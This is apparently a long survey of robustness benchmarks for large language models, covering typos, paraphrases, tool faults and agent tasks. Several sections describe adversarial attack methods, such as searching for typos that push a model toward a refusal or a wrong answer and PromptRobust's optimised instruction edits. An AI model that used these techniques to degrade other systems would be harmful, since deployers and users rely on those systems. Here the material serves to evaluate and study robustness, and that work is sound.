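# Robustness benchmarks for large language models: what they cover, how they score, and how their results compare

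## What a robustness benchmark is made of

A robustness benchmark tests how well a large language model handles changes to its input that should make no difference. Like an ordinary benchmark, it has a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run the model on each task at least twice, first with the original input, called the clean prompt, and then after a deliberate change to it, called a perturbation, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a new layout. The less the model's performance changes from the clean prompt to the perturbed one, the more robust the model is.

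The practical motive for robustness benchmarks is that researchers mostly evaluate models on tidy text, but people then use them on text full of typos, inconsistent capitals and improvised formatting. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for generating perturbations, makes this point.

Robustness is not the same thing as ability. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models as agents, meaning systems that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. On a set of professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of the ten, 88.0, and fell to 47.0 under perturbation. Kimi-K3 had the worst clean score, 40.0, and fell only to 39.0. Kimi-K3 is therefore the more robust of the two, and yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did better on the perturbed tasks. (The set had only 25 tasks, so the exact figures are rough.)

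Kumar and Mishra (2025) use the term more broadly in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. They also count safety, fairness and performance on data unlike the training data, and they complain that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare. They formally define a robust model as one whose output stays "stable or correct" under perturbation, but stability and correctness are different properties. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question is stable, while one that switches between wrong answers is unstable but loses no accuracy. Most benchmarks track correctness or quality, so they would show no drop in score for either model. For example, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to give accurate and relevant responses to perturbed text.

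### One item from start to finish

An item is one question or task, regardless of how it is worded. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) includes several items with every intermediate result, and one of them shows the whole procedure.

The clean prompt is a request for five tools of security management to overcome computer crime. Beaver-7B, a small open model, replied with a numbered list (security policies, intrusion detection, firewalls, antivirus software and physical security) and explained each entry in a sentence or two. A second model rated this answer 91.7. The researchers then swapped two words, so that the prompt read "five management of security tools to overcome computer crime?" Beaver-7B again listed five entries (authentication, encryption, firewalls, updates and monitoring), but gave each only a short sentence.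 The second model rated this answer 40.8. The rating fell by 50.9 points, so the performance drop rate, which is the fall as a percentage of the clean prompt's rating, is 55.5%.

The answer to the perturbed prompt is not wrong, and someone marking with a list of acceptable tools would probably have passed both answers and recorded no drop. One pair of answers also doesn't prove that the swapped words made the answer worse, since many models choose their words partly at random and might have produced a shorter list on a second run of the clean prompt. Researchers therefore average over many items. Across 1,000 prompts, word swaps lowered Beaver-7B's average rating by between 2.1% and 11.1%, depending on how many words were swapped, so the computer-crime item is an extreme case.

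### Five choices

The designers of a robustness benchmark have to choose five things: the tasks, the perturbations, the check that a perturbation preserves the meaning, the scorer, and the summary number. For its tasks, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses exam questions, while *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether a model can pick a software tool, call it properly and read its output.

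| Choice | Romanou and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six multiple-choice tests, school maths problems, short programming problems | Single calls to 16 software tools |
| Perturbations | Typos and spacing, added context, padding characters, paraphrases | Changes to the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the running environment |
| Meaning check | The correct answer must stay the same; a language model and three experts checked samples | Each variant inherits the correct result of its clean task, unless a simulated fault changes that result |
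| Scorer | Comparison with the known answer | Fixed rules that compare the call and its result with the expected ones |
| Summary number | Largest fall within a group of perturbations, in points; also the share of variance that comes from rewording | Clean success rate minus perturbed success rate, in points |

The choice of tasks can determine which model ranks as most robust. Xu and colleagues also tested their ten models on a second set of tasks, which involved operating ordinary software applications, and the robustness ranking was almost unrelated to the one for professional work. Kimi-K3 fell from first place on professional work to the middle of the ranking on the software tasks.

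The choice of perturbations matters at least as much. Claude Opus 4.5, an older commercial model from Anthropic, lost 6.49 points on average to the worst word-level change that Romanou and colleagues tried and 0.38 points to the worst paraphrase. A benchmark built only from paraphrases would have made the model look almost unaffected, though another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying their language. A single perturbation also changed the ranking of six freely downloadable models in 63% of cases, although some of these changes may come from models that were nearly tied to begin with. Even two studies of the same perturbation may not match, because each team writes its own code for it. *perturber* offers a shared catalogue of 68 definitions to address this.

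Unless a benchmark checks that its altered questions keep their original meaning, a drop in the score may reflect flawed questions rather than a fragile model. For instance, breaking up the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a maths problem. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that about 90% of the examples its attack programs generated either changed the meaning or misled human readers too.

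The scorer determines which differences count, as the two lists of security tools show. The choice of summary number can reverse a conclusion even when everything else is fixed. Averaged over the ten models in *AgentPerturb*, scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. The professional tasks lost more points (15.3 against 6.6), but the software tasks lost a larger share of their clean score (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues report the share so that a model with a low clean score doesn't look robust merely because its score had little room to fall.

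### Closed, short-answer and open questions

Who or what can grade an answer depends largely on how much freedom the model has in answering. A closed question offers a fixed list of options, as in a multiple-choice exam. A short-answer question leaves the wording to the model but has one correct answer, such as a date or the result of a sum. An open question, such as the request for five security tools, has no single correct answer, so a person or a program must judge the quality of the response.

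The literature's terms for question types are inconsistent and can mislead. Many writers use "open-ended" for questions that call for advice, explanation or an essay. Wang and colleagues, in the study that supplied the computer-crime item, use "open-ended" for short-answer questions, such as the date of Christmas, and "open" for the rest. Romanou and colleagues call school maths and programming problems "open-generation" tasks, although a grader can check a sum against the right number and a program by running it. The items themselves are a better guide to what a benchmark tested than these labels.

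Even items chosen as open questions sometimes have one correct answer. To select open questions, the 2023 study ranked prompts by the length of the answers they drew. One of its printed examples is nevertheless a riddle about a great Islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 1131, and the only correct answer is Omar Khayyam.

For closed and short-answer questions, researchers usually rely on heuristic scoring, which uses fixed rules to check whether the reply contains the right letter or number, or whether the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Open questions need a reward model, an LLM judge or human graders. A reward model is trained on human preferences between answers and returns a number for the quality of a response. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade a response or choose the better of two. Human graders cost much more. Any of these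 scorers can itself make mistakes when the text it is given changes.

### Accidents and attacks

Accidental and deliberate variations in prompts need separate measurements. An ordinary user may hit a neighbouring key or phrase a request oddly without intending any effect on the model, while an adversary searches through possible changes for one that does harm.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, measured how much the searching adds. Their program first calculates which words in a question most influence the model's output. It then generates candidate questions, each with one ordinary typing slip in one of those words: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a dropped letter or an extra space. It keeps the candidate that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", and repeats the process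 on that candidate until it reaches its limit on edits. In one maths problem, changing "year" to "yar" and "has" to "haas" was enough to produce a wrong final answer.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three sets of reasoning questions.

| Model | Clean prompt | Four random typos | Four searched-for typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
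| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

Random typos barely affected Gemma-7B, while the same number of chosen ones lowered its score by 8.3 points. The result for Vicuna-33B is more striking because the typos worked even though the program had searched for them on a different model. All three models are small and old by now, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between random and chosen changes is likely to persist. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap in six small models, with random and searched-for changes made at the same positions in the text. It supports the finding only loosely, because the study measured how improbable the text was under each model, not whether the model answered questions correctly, and the replacements did not have to preserve the meaning.

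A score under random changes is closer to an estimate of what ordinary users experience, while a score under changes found by search is closer to a worst case. Published work often blurs this distinction. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes everyday slips from an attacker's edits but calls both "adversarial prompts", acknowledging that this stretches the term, and uses attack programs to imitate normal users' mistakes. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts natural perturbations and designed attacks under separate headings but lists two benchmarks built with attack methods as natural.

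Randomly generated typos can also be unrealistic. By default, the typo generator in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of an error, a much higher rate than in most people's typing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that models respond differently to human-like typos and to naively generated ones. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) criticises earlier edits as largely theoretical and bases its own on keyboard layout and the slips people make when typing.

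### From test items to prompts to agents

The current line of benchmarks grew out of tests of language understanding around 2020. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write sentences that would fool a strong model at deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Other people confirmed the right answers, and the researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The items were new, so there were no unaltered originals to compare them with. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison possible by applying 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, a standard suite of language-understanding tests.

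By 2023 people were steering general-purpose models with written instructions. That year, Zhu and colleagues moved the perturbation from the single item to the template, which is the instruction and layout wrapped around many items. They reasoned that one damaged instruction can spoil the answers to all of them. Wang and colleagues also brought reward models and open questions into robustness testing that year with TREvaL, the benchmark behind the computer-crime example.

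Much of the newest work concerns agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies typos, paraphrases, altered tool descriptions and simulated timeouts to tasks from five existing tests of tool use, and benchmarks from Zheng's and Xu's teams followed within months. Robustness is somewhat harder to define for agents, because an agent can do something about a defective prompt. Xu and colleagues include perturbations that delete information the task requires. In one of their finance tasks, the perturbation removes a valuation figure for the acquiring company from the agent's notes. The correct answer is still $5,871.6 million, but the agent can now reach it only by noticing the gap and asking for the missing figure.

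## Which tasks and answer formats are tested

Most robustness benchmarks reuse tasks from existing tests, so their subjects and answer formats were usually chosen to measure ability. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustAlpacaEval, which reuses requests to a general assistant. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses tasks for agents that serve customers and look up facts. ToolRobustBench is an exception, because Zheng and colleagues wrote their own tools and tasks for it.

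| Benchmark | Tasks | Answer format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptRobust* | Eight tasks, from judging sentiment to translation and maths | Closed in nine datasets, free answers in four | 13 datasets, 6,751 items |
| *Brittlebench* | Exams, school maths, programming | Closed in six tests, short-answer in two | Eight tests |
| TREvaL | General questions from a search engine | Open | 1,000 questions |
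| RobustAlpacaEval | Requests to a general assistant | Open | Eleven wordings of each request |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Customer service, everyday errands, fact-finding | Many steps of tool use | A quarter of the tasks in two agent tests, plus 500 search questions |
| *AgentRobustBench* | Requests that call for a tool | Tool call | 199 seed tasks, 3,522 variants |
| *ToolRobustBench* | Single calls to 16 tools | Tool call and its result | 48 seed tasks, 2,016 variants |

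### Closed and short-answer tasks

The nine closed datasets in PromptRobust contain about 92% of its items. In most of them, the model judges whether a review is positive, a sentence is grammatical, two questions are duplicates, or one statement follows from another. The ninth is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The other four datasets test reading comprehension, translation (two sets) and maths. Two of the six models in the main results, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B-chat, have no scores on those four, so their averages cover only closed questions.

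Romanou and colleagues also rely on exams. Besides MMLU, they use GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC (school science), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. On all six exams, the model must reply with only the letter of its answer. They also use two short-answer tasks, GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (programming), but the average in the main results table covers only the exams.

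Multiple-choice answers can hide much of the damage that a perturbation does. Wang and colleagues argue in the TREvaL study that a model may still pick the right option because the perturbation was too weak to make it switch to another. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.4 after several typos are added, with the other three options at 0.2 each. The model is now much less certain, but it still selects the same letter, so the benchmark records no change.

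When a model can guess from a fixed set of answers, its measured drop in accuracy is smaller than its true loss, especially when there are few options. If a model knows the answers to a share *u* of the items and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *u* + (1 − *u*)/*k*. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the clean questions but only 60% of the perturbed ones. With two options, as in seven of the nine closed datasets in PromptRobust, its expected accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, which is half the true loss. With four options, it falls from 85% to 70%.

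Closed questions can also make a model seem to understand less than it does. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B lost 83% of its clean score on average. That leaves a score of at most 17%, but a model that no longer understood the reviews should still have labeled about half of them correctly by guessing. Vicuna probably stopped giving replies that could be scored as labels, which is a real failure but weak evidence of poor comprehension.

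The effect of rewording also depends on the exam. Romanou and colleagues found that rewording accounts for more than half of the variation in correctness on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty between questions account for most of it on the other four exams. They suspect that many models now perform similarly on MMLU and GPQA, so much of the remaining difference between models comes from sensitivity to wording.

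Guessing helps little on short-answer tasks, since a model will seldom guess the result of a sum correctly. Translation also has no fixed list of answers to choose from, but a sentence usually has several good translations, and a grader with only one reference translation may mark down a good alternative.

### Open tasks

Open tasks have the opposite problem. Almost any perturbation changes a long answer, and many of the changes do no harm.

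For TREvaL, Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from about 5,600 in Natural Questions, a public collection of search-engine queries, and discarded the reference answers. To select by answer length, they used answers from Beaver-7B, one of the models under test, so the set is weighted towards questions that Beaver-7B answered at length.

Cao and colleagues started from TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed version of a widely used test of assistants. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers checked and revised them all by hand. The wordings differ considerably, since turning one into another takes, on average, a number of word edits equal to 72% of their length.

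They wanted whole requests because they thought earlier work had perturbed the wrong thing. Much of that work rewords only the template and leaves the items alone, which suits a company that runs one instruction over thousands of customer records. But an ordinary user types a single message that combines the instruction and the material. One of their examples is a request for a story about a curious five-year-old boy who hates following rules. It contains no template to perturb, and the user has no labelled test set to show which wording works best.

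Long answers are hard to compare. Two good stories about the boy might not share a sentence, so a program that measured how much the text had changed would report a large effect from any paraphrase of the prompt, and probably from running the same prompt twice. Both benchmarks therefore grade quality, TREvaL with a reward model and RobustAlpacaEval with an LLM judge. They may detect a worse answer that a multiple-choice test would miss, but their scores depend on the grader being reliable.

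### Questions about beliefs

Some closed questions have no correct answer, such as the "agree" or "disagree" items in political and social surveys, which researchers give to language models to find out what values they express. Researchers can still measure how stable a model's answers are. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares such questions with objective ones under the same perturbations.

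They took three objective sets (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, which tests cultural knowledge) and three belief-style sets (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Models from four families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, had to choose exactly one labelled option every time. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words. For each item they then calculated

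*consistency* = (number of variants that drew the most common answer) / (number of valid variants).

A score of 1 means that the model gave the same answer to every variant, whether or not that answer was right.

Average consistency was 0.849 on the objective questions and 0.787 on the belief-style ones. The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Change | Objective | Belief-style | Gap |
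|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Replacing words with synonyms affects objective questions and survey questions about equally, but changing how the options are presented affects survey questions much more. Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a right answer keeps a model's response stable on objective questions. When there is no right answer, the model may treat the order or layout of the options as a hint about how to respond. They conclude that a single survey answer should not be taken as a model's stable belief unless it stays the same when the prompt changes.

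The figures for option order may understate consistency. Consistency cannot be lower than accuracy, because the most common answer is at least as common as the right one. A consistency of 0.485 therefore means that the models got fewer than half of the reordered objective questions right on average, which is surprisingly low for a group that includes school science. The analysis may have compared the letters instead of the options they labelled. The paper describes standardising answers when labels were substituted but does not mention reordered options. If the letters were left unchanged, a model that correctly followed an option from A to C would look inconsistent. The overall finding holds without the option-order figures, since average consistency over the other six changes is 0.910 for objective questions and 0.863 for belief-style ones.

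The answer scales may also explain part of the gap. A change from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers consistency as much as a change from "agree" to "disagree", and most objective questions have no options this close in meaning.

### Tool-using agents

An agent's answer is a series of actions. To change a flight, for example, a model chooses a tool, fills in its arguments (such as a reservation number), reads what the tool returns and decides what to do next. A benchmark can introduce a perturbation at any of these steps.

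AgentNoiseBench has the longest tasks of the three agent benchmarks here. They come from τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer over several turns; VitaBench, which covers errands such as ordering deliveries; and two sets of questions that require facts from more than one document. The benchmark adds two kinds of noise to these tasks. "User noise" makes instructions vague, contradictory, padded or off-topic, or has the user probe the limits of what is allowed. "Tool noise" makes tools fail or return incomplete, wrong, misleading or excessive information. In one example, a traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation includes. The vague version leaves out the reservation, and in a tool failure the booking system returns only a "service unavailable" error.

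Wang and colleagues drew these categories from logs of real use, but a language model writes the noise itself, following instructions that the researchers tuned to make it as damaging as possible to a strong reference agent while keeping the task solvable. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to typical use. It is also debatable whether some of the tasks remain solvable. In the suitcase example, the booking system should return one bag in economy but instead returns three bags in first class. An agent that trusts this output will give the wrong answer, and it could discover the error only by checking again or noticing a clue elsewhere.

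*AgentRobustBench* sorts its 22 perturbations by the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its world:

- **Observation** is what the agent reads. The perturbations here are typos in the request and paraphrases of the request or of the tools' descriptions.
- **Action** is what the agent can do. Here the benchmark adds a decoy tool, often with the same name as the right one.
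- **Reward** is what makes one choice better than another. The perturbations alter names and descriptions that bear on cost or speed, for instance by giving a decoy a name ending in "Fast". The scoring itself stays the same.
- **Transition** is what happens after the agent acts. The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent gets another turn.

The researchers linked each perturbation either to a published study or to a fault that developers had reported in real agent software, which is better evidence of realism than most benchmarks offer.

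ToolRobustBench perturbs 48 seed tasks in 14 ways, with changes that range from the tool's description to the running environment, at three levels of severity. The seven models each made 2,016 attempts at the perturbed tasks and 192 at the clean ones, which they ran four times. The 15,456 instances the benchmark reports are the total of these attempts across all seven models, not separate tasks. The many variants help to separate the effects of different perturbations, but 48 tasks are a narrow sample of what people do with tools.

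The three benchmarks also define success differently. AgentNoiseBench keeps the outcome tests of its source benchmarks and averages four runs of each task. AgentRobustBench checks the tool call against fixed rules and gives full credit to an agent that retries correctly after a simulated error. Zheng and colleagues count a success only when the model chooses the right tool, supplies valid and correct arguments, and gets the expected result. When they perturb the running environment, the model must also judge whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred and whether to retry.

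### How far agents fall

All three benchmarks show agents coping better with awkward wording than with trouble from their tools, though the size of the difference varies.

In AgentNoiseBench, noise reduced success by an average of 20.8% of the clean score. Averaged over the 25 model settings in the main results, success on τ²-bench was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. On VitaBench, the figures were 41%, 33% and 32%, so the two kinds of noise did almost equal harm. Wang and colleagues say tool noise does more harm because a model can often use its general knowledge of language to work out what a confused customer meant, but can't use it to recover a missing reservation record. That seems right for τ²-bench, but the VitaBench results suggest that how much more harm tool noise does depends a good deal on the task.

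In AgentRobustBench, changes to observations lowered the scores of all 21 models by less than 5 percentage points. Decoy tools typically lowered them by 10 to 20 points, errors after the first call by about 30, and misleading names and descriptions by about 40. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed commercial model in the study, started at 70.9% and lost 4.9, 15.7, 27.6 and 32.6 points respectively. Larger models had better clean scores but not reliably smaller drops. The action and reward figures are less certain because one of the five source benchmarks, ToolEyes, has no variants in those two groups, yet its tasks count toward the clean score. Some of the drop may therefore come from comparing different sets of tasks.

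The models in ToolRobustBench had a 97.9% success rate on clean tasks. This fell to 91.8% when the tool's description changed, 77.3% when the request changed, 68.8% when the running environment malfunctioned and 45.5% when the tool's output was faulty. The environment figure partly reflects the extra judgements that success requires there. Combining perturbations lowered success further. For five selected pairs at medium severity, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% when only the more harmful perturbation in each pair was applied.

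Changing the request lowers scores by about 20 points in ToolRobustBench and by fewer than 5 in AgentRobustBench. The results are compatible because the benchmarks change requests in different ways. AgentRobustBench uses typos and paraphrases, which keep all the necessary information. ToolRobustBench, by Zheng and colleagues, also omits details, adds distractions and makes requests self-contradictory.

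Some of the largest losses occur partly because the information needed to answer is missing. The hardest perturbation in ToolRobustBench removes evidence from the tool's output, and models succeeded on only 14.2% of those attempts. Working from the same damaged outputs, a person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 mild cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 severe cases. In the other 13 severe cases, the output alone did not contain enough information, so the models' failures there are a poor measure of how well they handle incomplete evidence.

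### Finding the step that failed

A final score shows that an agent failed but not where it failed, which often determines the remedy. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this by testing GPT-5.4-mini on two groups of 30 tasks. They perturbed the user's request in one group and the names and descriptions of the tools in the other. The model solved 21 tasks in each group, so a benchmark that scored only the outcome would have given both groups the same score.

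The researchers then tried a different repair on each group. For the perturbed requests, they told the model to reason step by step about the tool's arguments, and it still solved 21. For the perturbed tools, they put an explicit alias beside each altered name, and the model solved all 30. They concluded that the model had mainly been choosing the wrong tool in both groups, so help with the arguments came after the mistake. The experiment supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because the aliases partly undo the perturbation and nobody tested a remedy for tool choice on the perturbed requests.

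A program diagnoses each failure by a fixed procedure, without an LLM judge. It first labels the visible error, such as a wrong argument, then works backwards through the call to find the earliest step that could have caused it. If the model had already chosen the wrong tool, the program attributes the failure to tool selection. About nine in ten failures under perturbed requests began with the choice of tool, while about nine in ten failures under faulty tool outputs began with the values the model supplied. The researchers checked 98 failed attempts and found that correcting the blamed step would have made 71 of them succeed. It would not have fixed any of the 22 attempts with several independent faults, so a single label for the cause is too simple for them.

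AgentRobustBench provides a similar breakdown for failures after a simulated tool error. One small model, trained only on clean examples, failed 808 such attempts. In 53% of them it made another call but got it wrong, and in nearly all the rest it made no call, often telling the user that the tool had failed and to try again later. A model of the same size trained on perturbed examples failed 702 attempts, 13% fewer. Most of the improvement came from giving up less often. Failures in which the model gave up fell from 380 to about 240, while those with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Second calls also became slightly more reliable, with about 52% correct, up from 47%.

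Outcome scores can also be too generous, because an agent may reach the right result by a faulty route. Wang and colleagues define a stricter measure for AgentNoiseBench that counts a task as solved only if the outcome is correct and every step was valid, but their headline results use ordinary outcome success. They also varied when the noise arrived, and for most models noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. They suggest that an agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left late, while in the middle it acts more confidently on what it has just read.

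Their breakdown by type of noise is less dependable. GPT-4.1's clean score on delivery tasks is 38.0 in one appendix table and 48.6 in another, and three models have identical rows of results for one of the search datasets.

AgentRobustBench and ToolRobustBench both list testing only single requests as a limitation. Zheng and colleagues note that their tasks do not test long-range planning or calls that depend on one another. As AgentRobustBench points out, it is hard to predict how longer tasks would affect the measured drops, because an agent with more turns can ask for clarification and recover but can also compound its errors.

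## Which changes to the input are tested

How much a perturbation harms a model's performance depends on which part of the input it changes, what kind of change it makes, how the researchers chose it, and how strong it is.

A perturbation can change a prompt's instruction, worked examples, question, answer options or layout, or add text around them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the location matters by swapping adjacent letters in different parts of school maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the material needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21.0 points across four models, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in an equally long irrelevant passage.

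Most benchmarks group changes to the input by size, from single characters through words and added sentences to paraphrases of the whole text. The size of a change is a poor predictor of how much it lowers a model's score. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) describes four small edits to requests whose purpose a model had to identify. Among the 28 models that did the task reasonably well, typos lowered scores the most, swapping adjacent words lowered them by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation or capital letters had almost no effect.

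Researchers can choose changes at random, search for ones that harm the model's performance, or target words that look important. TrustGen, the benchmark in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, uses a program to extract a text's key terms and misspell them. These misspellings aren't tuned against a particular model, but they affect important words more often than ordinary typos would.

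Papers use different units for the strength of a change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues set it as a share of the words. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) sets it as a number of words, 4 or 16, so the 4-word setting alters 40% of a ten-word question but 2% of a 200-word passage. The stated strength can also be wrong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) prints an example that is supposed to have one typo every four words, but it begins "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements", with an error in every second word.

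| Study | Part changed | Kind of change | How chosen | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptRobust* | Instruction | Characters, words, added text, rewording | Search for damage | Up to a limit on similarity or edits |
| *Brittlebench* | Wording and edges of the prompt, added context | Characters, words, spacing, padding, paraphrase | Fixed rules, random placement or a language model | Default settings, varied for a few changes |
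| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | Single characters, filler words | At random | 5% to 30% of words |

### Searching for the worst instruction

For PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues perturb only the instruction, and they look for a single change that spoils the answers to a whole set of items. Call the instruction *P*, an item *x*, its correct answer *y*, the model *f* and the change δ. The attack program looks for

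the δ in *C* that maximises Σ *L*( *f*([*P* + δ, *x*]), *y* ),

where the sum runs over every item in the dataset. *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. *C* is the set of permitted changes, without which the program could simply replace the instruction with gibberish.

The researchers adapted seven existing attacks for this purpose. The table shows how each one changed the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem" and the average performance drop rate it caused over 13 datasets.

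| Attack | Method | Result in the example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typing errors inside words | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | Typing errors inside words | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms or similar words | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 31% |
| BertAttack | Synonyms or words that fit the context | "sum" for "answer" | 33% |
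| CheckList | A random string of ten letters and digits at the end | "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| StressTest | An empty phrase at the end | "and false is not true" | 11% |
| Semantic | An instruction written in another language and translated into English | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

The limits in *C* differ between attacks. TextBugger and the two word-level attacks must keep the changed sentence's similarity to the original above a threshold (0.80 or 0.84 out of 1), measured by a program that turns both sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. DeepWordBug may make up to 30 single-character edits, which is generous for an instruction of about 85 characters. Changes within these limits can still alter the instruction's meaning, as when "address" replaces "answer".

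The paper's introduction gives an average drop of 39% for word-level attacks, but its results table, which is the better source, gives 31% and 33% for the two attacks of this kind. The table's averages are also inexact. The plain means across the 13 datasets are higher for all seven attacks, including 34% and 35% for the two word-level ones. The order of the seven attacks is the same either way.

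These averages also combine very different results. BertAttack lowered scores by 52% on one set of inference questions and by 10% on one of the translation sets. PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* breaks the results down by model. The same attack lowered scores by 84% for Vicuna-13B and by 16% for UL2, an open model from Google. Across all seven attacks, scores fell by 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama2-13B-chat, 18% for ChatGPT, 13% for Flan-T5-large, and 8% each for UL2 and GPT-4.

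The tie between UL2 and GPT-4 is misleading. Each search requires about 100 passes through a dataset, which was too expensive on GPT-4, so the researchers tested GPT-4 with prompts crafted against ChatGPT. UL2's score therefore measures how well it withstands attacks aimed at it, while GPT-4's measures how far ChatGPT's weaknesses carry over to it. Attacks generally transfer poorly between models. BertAttack prompts crafted against ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5% and Vicuna-13B's by 8%, compared with 21% and 84% for prompts crafted against those models. Even so, the transferred word-level prompts lowered GPT-4's performance by 18% and 27%, while the other five attacks lowered it by at most 3%.

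The choice of starting instructions probably inflates all the drops somewhat. The researchers wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked only the three with the best clean scores. Some of those three will have scored well partly by luck, so almost any rewording would appear to lower the score. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

### Fifteen fixed changes

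Romanou and colleagues do not search for damage. Brittlebench applies the same fifteen perturbations to every model, in four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted stop words (such as "of" and "to"), spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces at random points, merged words and split words.
- **Prompt padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Prompt augmentation:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
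- **Paraphrasing:** GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, changes the grammar, or rewrites the question freely.

The next table gives the average percent accuracy on the six exams and the points lost to the worst perturbation in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
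| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lower every model's score by a similar amount, and model size makes little difference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B lose about as much as Claude Opus 4.5. The effect of padding varies far more between models. It barely changes the two commercial models' scores, but adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 16.47 points. Smaller tests on Gemma, Mistral and Phi models gave broadly similar results.

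The October 2026 version of the paper puts the largest drop in average performance at about 21%. Papers that cite 12%, such as *perturber*, rely on an earlier version. The new figure appears to be the 21.61 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost when quotation marks were added, which is the worst result in the table and about half of that model's clean score. As with Vicuna-13B on the film reviews, the model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. When the prompt included both worked examples and the quotation marks, the model scored 10.67%, well below the score expected from guessing.

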